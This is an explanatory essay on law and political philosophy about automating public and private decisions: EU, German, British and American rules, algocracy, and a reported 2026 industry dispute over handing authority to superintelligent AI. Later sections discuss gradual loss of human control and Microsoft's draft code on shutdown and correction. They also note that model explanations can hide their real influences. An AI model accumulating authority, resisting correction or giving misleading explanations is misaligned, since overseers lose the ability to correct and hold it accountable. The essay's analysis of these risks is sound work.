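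That rewording would not itself change which decisions can be automated, because a ban with three exceptions allows the same decisions as a permission limited to three cases. It might still affect rulings, since judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. The more important change concerned contracts. Regulators have held that automation is not necessary for a contract if a less intrusive method would work as well, and a human decision may be such a method. Under the proposal, a lender could automate a decision even if a person could make it. Since a person can decide almost any loan application, this would remove the main obstacle to automating loan decisions.

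The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first dropped the whole amendment. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomed the deletion. The amendment returned in a different form in May 2026. The draft from the Council of the EU (2026) restored the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble kept the Commission's point that a lender may automate a decision even if a person could make it. The preamble added that a lender with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The lender would thus have to compare automated methods only with each other, not with a human decision. A June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no further changes to these passages.

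The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law) summarises the position on research, sensitive data and cookies but does not mention automated decisions. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two sides agree on a new text, the original Article 22 applies.

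### No discretion, no official

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a fully automated decision if another legal provision permits this and the law leaves neither discretion nor a *margin of appreciation*. An authority has a margin of appreciation when courts review its assessment only in part, as with an examiner's mark. The test does not depend on how serious the decision is. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found only a few uses in practice, such as notices for the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration.

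Whether a parking fine passes this test depends on how a country has written its law. In the Netherlands, the charge for unpaid parking is legally a tax assessment. If everyone who fails to pay owes a fixed amount, there is no discretion, and a provision like section 35a would allow software to issue the charge. In Germany, illegal parking is an administrative offence. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover such offences, and the law that does gives the authority discretion over whether to pursue them. By the standard of section 35a, software could not issue the German fine on its own.

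The test also ignores how hard the facts are to establish. The exemption for unloading leaves no discretion, but a passing camera cannot show who is unloading. German law partly makes up for this in section 24, which requires an authority using automation to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the software would have missed. This would help the driver with the sofa if she got a chance to report the delivery before the fine became final. Taxpayers have a more definite right, because they can use a special section of the tax return to ask for an official to examine it. Officials also examine returns that they pick at random or that the tax office's risk software flags.

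Residence permits are a more difficult case. Under German law, the foreign spouse of a German living in Germany is entitled to a permit if she meets the conditions. The immigration office has no discretion, so software could in principle approve her application if the law expressly allowed full automation. The software would still need a way to establish that the marriage is genuine. Other relatives *may* receive a permit if necessary to avoid exceptional hardship. The word "may" gives the office discretion, so section 35a rules out full automation.

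If the legislature changed "may" to "must", the office would lose its discretion but would still have to judge whether an elderly mother's loneliness is an exceptional hardship. Courts can fully review such a judgement, so it involves no margin of appreciation, and the wording of section 35a would no longer exclude a machine. Some legal scholars want to extend the exclusion to such vague terms, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that the section's legislative history does not support this. The German test therefore covers many evaluative decisions but not all of them.

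An authority can also exercise its discretion in advance, through internal guidelines. If these specify that every applicant over 75 with no relatives abroad gets a permit, an official applying them has little left to decide. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat such guidelines as a borderline case. People have still made the choice, but for a whole group, and an applicant of 74 in worse circumstances loses the individual judgement she was supposed to get under a law that says "may".

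Bavaria abandoned the discretion test in 2022. Its authorities must instead regularly check that their algorithms are appropriate and objective. They must also offer advice and hearings in person or by other non-digital means, with contact details that are easy to find. This protects the mother better if she can explain her circumstances to someone who can change the result than if the hearing only collects information for the same program.

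### Supervising high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates AI systems and does not specify who makes the decision. Article 14 requires developers to design *high-risk* systems so that people can supervise them effectively. These include many of the systems used for decisions on benefits, credit, jobs, school places and asylum. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

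These duties do not require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people from a distance, for example by facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The second check helps less if both people make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts 30 per cent of false matches. Both would accept only 9 per cent if their errors were unrelated, but the full 30 per cent if the same lookalikes fooled them both.

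A system in one of the listed areas is exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, however an agency describes them. It would therefore probably not have covered the Home Office's visa tool, which the Home Office said only allocated applications.

Article 14 is law but does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The AI part of the digital omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Parliament voted on the delay in June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

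### Licensed people only

Some American states reserve decisions for members of a profession. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or change care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the patient's history and the requesting doctor's recommendation. The act does not stop insurers from using software to approve treatment automatically. Like Norway's automated immigration approvals, this saves people a wait without the risk that software will refuse them.

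A licensed doctor can sign a denial without really reviewing the case. In 2023, before the Californian act, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that its system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures. The act requires more than a signature because the professional must consider the individual patient, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. An investigator would still need the insurer's records to prove that a professional had failed to do this.

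Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on psychotherapy. Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for certain supporting tasks such as analysing notes from a recorded session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

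A therapist could approve the treatment plan without reading it, but her signature can't get around the ban on therapeutic communication, so the ban is much easier to enforce. The ban also has a bigger drawback, because it applies even when the program is good and the client can't otherwise find a therapist. The German Ethics Council considered the benefit to such clients important enough to weigh case by case. Companies can also avoid the Illinois law by selling a chatbot as a self-help product, since the law exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy, even though a lonely user may talk to both kinds of program in much the same way.

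### Britain's permission with safeguards

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with new rules, which have applied since February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically even if none of the three exceptions applies. They still need a lawful ground for using personal data, and tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

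In return, they must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards are close to those in the GDPR, so little has changed for a bank that already relied on the contract exception. An employer screening job applications has gained more freedom. In the EU, it must show that full automation is necessary for a contract or obtain consent, which applicants can hardly refuse freely. In Britain, it can usually rely on its legitimate interest in filling the job efficiently, as long as that interest outweighs the harm to applicants.

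The British act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a token signature should not count as such involvement. But ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what involvement is meaningful and which effects are significant. A government that wanted more automation could relax either standard without passing another act.

### Moral reasons and nominal reviewers

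Each test has some moral reason behind it, but the rules differ in what happens when an organisation adds a reviewer who approves everything.

| Rule | Moral reason | Effect of a nominal reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Somebody should take responsibility for a grave decision | Avoids the ban unless a regulator or court looks behind the signature |
| Section 35a | People should make choices that the law leaves open | Avoids the section, which covers only full automation |
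| AI Act, Article 14 | People should be able to correct the machine | Leaves the duties in place but may appear to meet them |
| California's insurance act | A competent, accountable person should refuse care | Appears to meet the rule if the reviewer has a licence |
| British act of 2025 | People should be able to challenge a decision | Avoids the safeguards only if the involvement passes as meaningful |

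The discretion test is the most closely tied to a moral argument. Where the law lets an official choose between outcomes, somebody has to decide what matters in each case, and the applicant can reasonably ask who did. But the test would not have stopped Robodebt, because its designers treated the debts as the result of a formula. Germany's requirement that authorities investigate the facts themselves would have been a bigger obstacle, because the Australian department left that work to the people it was accusing.

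The effect test is less closely tied to the reason for it. High stakes strengthen the case for having a person answer for a decision, but under the referral rule they can also be a reason to use the machine. Article 22 allows for this by letting legislatures make exceptions. The exception for contracts is hard to justify in the same way, because what counts as necessary can depend on what is convenient for the company.

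Supervision relies on the testable claim that a person will catch the machine's errors. The experiments with radiologists and physicians suggest that training and awareness of automation bias are not enough to ensure this. Article 14 would be more convincing if it required organisations to measure how many planted or known errors their supervisors find.

Requiring a licensed professional's signature can provide more accountability than requiring an anonymous clerk's, because a physician who signs without reading risks her livelihood and not only her current job. Licensing also protects the profession's income, so legislators should ask for evidence that a task needs professional training before reserving it. The case for requiring a licensed professional is strong for decisions to refuse cancer treatment and weaker for offering an exercise that helps people fall asleep.

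Regulators can make nominal review harder by defining what a reviewer must do. California's privacy agency has done this for companies that automate significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. From January 2027, a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The definition sets no minimum review time, but if an office records when each file is opened and closed, an investigator can work out whether a clerk with 400 files a day had time to analyse them.

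## Should machines hold political authority, and who sets the limit?

When a parliament passes a budget or decides which decisions agencies may automate, it binds everyone, including the people who voted against it. Such decisions need *legitimacy*, which makes it right for a body to decide for others and gives them reason to accept the outcome. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) distinguishes legitimacy from accuracy and fairness. A passer-by would not be entitled to set bail conditions even if he might set fairer ones than the magistrate.

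Automation can also shift political power without a vote. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that when courts began to consult COMPAS, the company that made it gained influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state, though it had been neither elected nor appointed to any office.

### The threat of algocracy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses the word *algocracy* for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what people can do within the system. No machine has to seize power, and officials may still sign everything. His argument is short:

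1. A legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses. Software puts each item wherever a shelf has room, which wastes less space, but workers can no longer find anything without the software. A tax office could end up in a similar position through a series of sensible changes. It might start with a published rule for choosing whom to audit, replace the rule with a learning program, and then connect that program to those of other agencies, until nobody could say why a particular audit had begun.

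Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses to look for tax evaders, though not every line of its code. Knowing the program's purpose isn't enough. This is a demanding standard, since few people understand the tax law they live under now. Danaher replies that people's dependence on experts is a compromise, and that societies should reduce it if they can.

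A weaker standard seems more workable. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, requires that reasonably competent members of a community be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately. An ordinary voter can't check the finance minister's forecast, but an opposition party can hire an economist who can. If no human understands the program behind the forecast, the opposition can't hire anyone to check it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) would accept "credible substitutes" for reasons, and an outside audit might be one. But an audit can show how often a program meets its target without showing whether the public would accept that target.

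Danaher doubts the usual remedies. Human reviewers may not understand the program, and if they alone understand it, they become a new elite. Giving every citizen a personal AI adviser might lead people to defer to the adviser instead. Yet he does not recommend dismantling these systems, because they can catch tax evaders whom officials miss and might be less biased. He judges a procedure by its results as well as by how it treats people, so in his view large enough benefits could outweigh the problem he identifies.

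In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) objects that opacity is not wrong in itself. It makes a government illegitimate by violating duties owed to the public, and algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Even if they don't, the ministers who install them do. If ministers can't explain a tax because they left its design to a program they don't understand, they have failed in their duty to the public.

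### Can competence justify authority?

The opposing view is that whoever decides best should decide. The philosopher David Estlund set out an argument for it, which he himself rejects, and Danaher reconstructs it as follows:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them.
2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which outcomes these are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
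4. Authority should therefore go to them.

Estlund calls rule by the knowledgeable *epistocracy*. The argument works just as well if a machine replaces the knowledgeable people in the second step, and anyone who judges governments only by results will find it hard to reject. If a program managed a country's dams so well that 200 fewer people drowned each year, a minister would need a very good reason to switch it off.

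Estlund's best-known reply is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat but have no right to order her to eat it. The reply is weaker for the dams, because they need a single policy and somebody has to choose it.

A more damaging problem is that citizens disagree about which outcomes are good, so they also disagree about who is competent. Suppose a machine correctly forecasts that a fuel tax will cut a country's emissions by 8 per cent and cost rural drivers 300 euros a year each. Voters can accept both numbers and still disagree about the tax. Recommending it also requires a judgement about how much a rural driver's money matters compared with the climate, and a good forecasting record is no evidence that the machine's judgement on this is right.

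Competence therefore justifies authority best where citizens have already settled the goal. Many legislatures give their central bank an inflation target and let its experts set interest rates. Even then, the choice of rate isn't neutral, because a higher rate helps savers and hurts people with mortgages. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) holds that algorithms should assist political decision-makers, not replace them, since the final decision belongs to the people. The principle is sound, but a parliament that receives a finished 2,000-page budget from a machine on Monday and votes on Friday has too little time to check it, much like the clerk with 400 files a day.

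### What people say and what they click

A machine could try to avoid imposing its own priorities by inferring citizens' political wishes from what they buy, read and watch, much as recommendation software already infers a shopper's tastes. The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity calls this a "democracy of recommendations". In the UOC interview *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, he objects that it replaces people's explicit will with the implicit will of the consumer, and argues that what people want depends on what they say they want.

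A citizen's behavior can differ from her votes without any confusion on her part. A smoker may buy cigarettes every day and vote for a higher tobacco tax because she hopes it will help her quit. Software that inferred her wishes from her purchases would lower the tax, because the purchases show her habit but not what she thinks of it.

Even perfect knowledge of everyone's wishes would not reveal a single popular will. Suppose a city can afford one of three things, and its voters fall into three equal groups:

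- One group prefers buses to schools and schools to a tax cut.
- Another prefers schools to a tax cut and a tax cut to buses.
- The last prefers a tax cut to buses and buses to schools.

A machine can't always find a policy that a majority of voters prefers to every alternative. Suppose two thirds of voters prefer buses to schools, two thirds prefer schools to a tax cut, and two thirds prefer a tax cut to buses. Whichever option the machine picks, a majority would rather have another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and it affects elections too. But in an election, voters know the rule that settles the outcome, and they can campaign to change it or to change one another's minds.

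Digital traces can still be useful evidence. Bus card data may show the travel patterns of night-shift workers, many of whom never come to a public meeting. Innerarity expects governments to use algorithms more and more, and he sets conditions for this instead of rejecting it. He also warns that people who judge a political system only by results are starting to find the Chinese model "not so bad after all", so he wants democracies both to defend their procedures and to govern better.

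### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated power to expert agencies, such as those that regulate drug safety or air pollution. A legislature cannot match such an agency's expertise, and the agency may drift from the purpose it was created for. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that people who delegate decisions to advanced AI face the same two problems, and looks for solutions in American administrative law.

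One solution is to give machines a stated mandate, much as the US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Congress must be especially explicit when it hands over a question of major importance. An instruction to "improve public health" would barely limit a machine, since it could justify either banning alcohol or building cycle paths. Caputo adds that people might keep some decisions entirely or mostly for themselves, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military. Someone must also interpret the mandate. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and there is at least as much reason not to let a machine decide the extent of its own powers.

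Agencies must also give their true reasons for a decision. A court that knows little about air pollution can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and whether its conclusion follows, which lawyers call *hard look review*. The court will not accept a justification that the agency thought of afterwards. Caputo hopes that methods for inspecting a model's workings might eventually give more assurance about models than anyone has about human officials. Today's language models fall well short of this, because their explanations can leave out what actually influenced their answers.

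Before an American agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. The comments give the agency knowledge it lacks and give people a part in the decision, which Danaher fears they will lose. A machine could answer a million comments individually even if none of them could change its conclusion. An auditor could test for this by submitting a good objection and checking whether the draft rule changes.

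Caputo applies these lessons to AI safety, where somebody has to decide how capable a new system must be before its developer has to test it for serious dangers. He suggests that an AI could research and propose this threshold under clear guidance, while an accountable person accepts or rejects it. This division is sensible as long as the person has the time and independent information needed to reject the AI's proposal.

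Human-run agencies are slow, which makes them easier to supervise. Courts can examine a few dozen major rules a year, but not the 5,000 a machine might write. An AI agency would probably need a limit on how many rules it could issue, which would take away some of the speed that would make a government want one.

A legislature also needs a way to take the power back. In principle Congress can repeal any power it has given away, but it has needed a new law to do so since 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down the device that let one chamber cancel an agency's decision. The president can veto that law, as President Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared to build a border wall. An expiry date works better, because the power then lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it.

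### The quarrel of November 2026

Until recently, the debate about rule by machines was mostly among philosophers and lawyers, but on 25 November 2026 it became a public quarrel between the companies that build AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. She cited people familiar with internal discussions. The reasoning, which starts from driverless cars, is that once machines prevent deaths better than people do, refusing to let them decide looks irrational or even unethical.

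Mills linked this view to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward. Mills also reported Amodei's view that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

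Rival executives had already spoken out, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

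Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces a post in which he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He argued that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI, even if an autocrat or a machine would decide better. This argument is close to Estlund's reply to the epistocrat. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Axios stood by its story. She also notes that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, and Amodei used the same phrase about giving governance to AI.

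All the companies in the quarrel had commercial interests at stake. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their initial price on the day of the quarrel, as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. OpenAI and Meta compete with it, and some executives fear that talk of handing over decisions will feed a public backlash against the industry. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they repeat slogans about human control without building anything different. He has a point about the products, since every large developer sells systems that do more and more work alone. But the criticism also applies to Anthropic, which told investors that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September.

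Amodei distinguishes between machines that govern, which he opposes, and machines that complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he has mixed views. The distinction is useful for a single task but breaks down when many tasks are automated one after another. Suppose a finance ministry automates the revenue forecast, then the choice of which hospitals to repair, then the level of each benefit, and so on through 200 tasks. A machine ends up writing the budget, although no single step handed over the government. The economy in Amodei's 2024 essay, where AI systems decide what to reward, would count as governing from the start, because that is among the most political decisions there are. He presented it as one possibility and said that the distribution could derive from human values, which leaves open who would decide what those values require.

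In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Axios's framing uncharitable because people already leave some decisions to AI when they let it write software. But he thinks no lab has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems, and every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building them.

### Whose control?

Two months earlier, in September 2026, Microsoft had published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. The draft ranks human control above capability. It requires a model to accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and to stay within the scope people have authorised. If a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it must fail the task. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* describes the approach as accepting a narrower system in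 exchange for staying in control.

These are commitments for the future. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* explains that Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft and that a revised version is to guide development from 2027. The company also has a commercial interest, since customers may well pay for a reputation for caution. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* reports that Microsoft presents these models as an alternative to the OpenAI technology it has long relied on. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei against the slogans in November, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

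"Human control" in Microsoft's draft code also means control by particular humans. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the code comes first, followed by the policies of the organisation running the model and then the user's instructions. If a benefits office ran such a model, Microsoft's rules would outrank the office's, and a claimant who wasn't using the model would have no place in the order. That ranking is reassuring when a rule stops a government from using the model for mass surveillance of civilians, which the draft forbids, but it still leaves a company to decide what a public authority's machine may do.

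Microsoft invited the public to comment on the draft for six weeks, much as an American agency would. But an agency has to deal with serious objections or risk losing in court, while Microsoft can ignore them.

### Taking a decision back

A society that can no longer take back a decision it delegated has given that decision away, whatever the law says.

A government that hands a task to software may lose the skill to do it before it tries to take the task back. If software drafts the national budget for twenty years, the last officials who have done it themselves will retire, and a parliament that wants people to do the job again will find nobody who knows how. Nobody has measured such a loss for a whole society, and the nearest evidence, from doctors who began using AI, is mixed. A ministry could guard against this by having its staff draft part of each budget without the software, though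 that would duplicate some work.

Competition can make it impractical for people to take decisions back from machines. Dean Ball, who leads a team on long-term strategy at OpenAI, imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than its rivals can. If human managers only slow it down, they have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If every company does this, people lose control of the economy without anyone deciding that they should. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, where he writes for himself and not his employer, Ball says many people in the industry privately expect this kind of outcome. The same pressure could act on governments, because a state that insisted on human deliberation might fear one that did not.

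The most serious loss would be people's power to enforce limits on their government. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse it. If machines did the policing and the paperwork, and data centres produced the revenue, a government could do without most of its people. A constitution might still entitle parliament to switch the machines off, but people could no longer force the government to comply by refusing to cooperate.

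States funded by oil offer a partial test, since they too can operate without taxing most of their citizens. Many political scientists think oil money helps autocrats stay in power, though others dispute how strong the effect is. Norway remained democratic, but its democratic institutions were already well established when it found oil. If the comparison holds, a country should secure its means of taking decisions back from machines before it depends on them, because doing so afterwards would be much harder.

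### Who sets the limit?

Amodei thinks society, governments, companies and individual consumers should each decide part of what to automate, with no single decision-maker. This suits private choices, where one person can let an agent book her holidays and her neighbour can refuse, but not a public budget or a criminal code, which citizens can't opt out of. If a company's product determines how a ministry makes such decisions, the company has taken on a political role without a mandate.

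Many people say they would accept machines in politics, though support varies widely by country. In 2021 IE University in Spain published a survey of 2,769 people in eleven countries. Among European respondents, 51 per cent favoured reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an algorithm. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were opposed. About 75 per cent of Chinese respondents were in favour, and 60 per cent of Americans were opposed. The survey predates ChatGPT, and some respondents may have been expressing dissatisfaction with their politicians rather than support for algorithms.

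In a more recent survey, from June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults about particular tasks. About 70 per cent accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but most wanted it to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. People seem to distinguish governing from carrying out tasks, as Amodei does, but they accept AI in an area where the Dutch and Australian governments did great harm.

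Such figures measure acceptance, which Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish from legitimacy. The public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out, and people tend to stop questioning a system once they use it every day. A survey majority could therefore be wrong about whether a machine's authority is justified. It also can't grant that authority, because respondents answer in a few seconds, hear no opposing argument and aren't responsible for the result.

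An elected legislature is the better body to set the limit for decisions that bind everyone, since voters can replace it and it has to debate in public. If it passed this task to a machine, it would give up the choice of priorities that Moor reserved for people. But it should not set the limit alone. The Dutch parliament passed the legislation behind SyRI, and a court had to strike that legislation down. The Australian government ran Robodebt for years without changing the law, and conceded only when a recipient took it to court.
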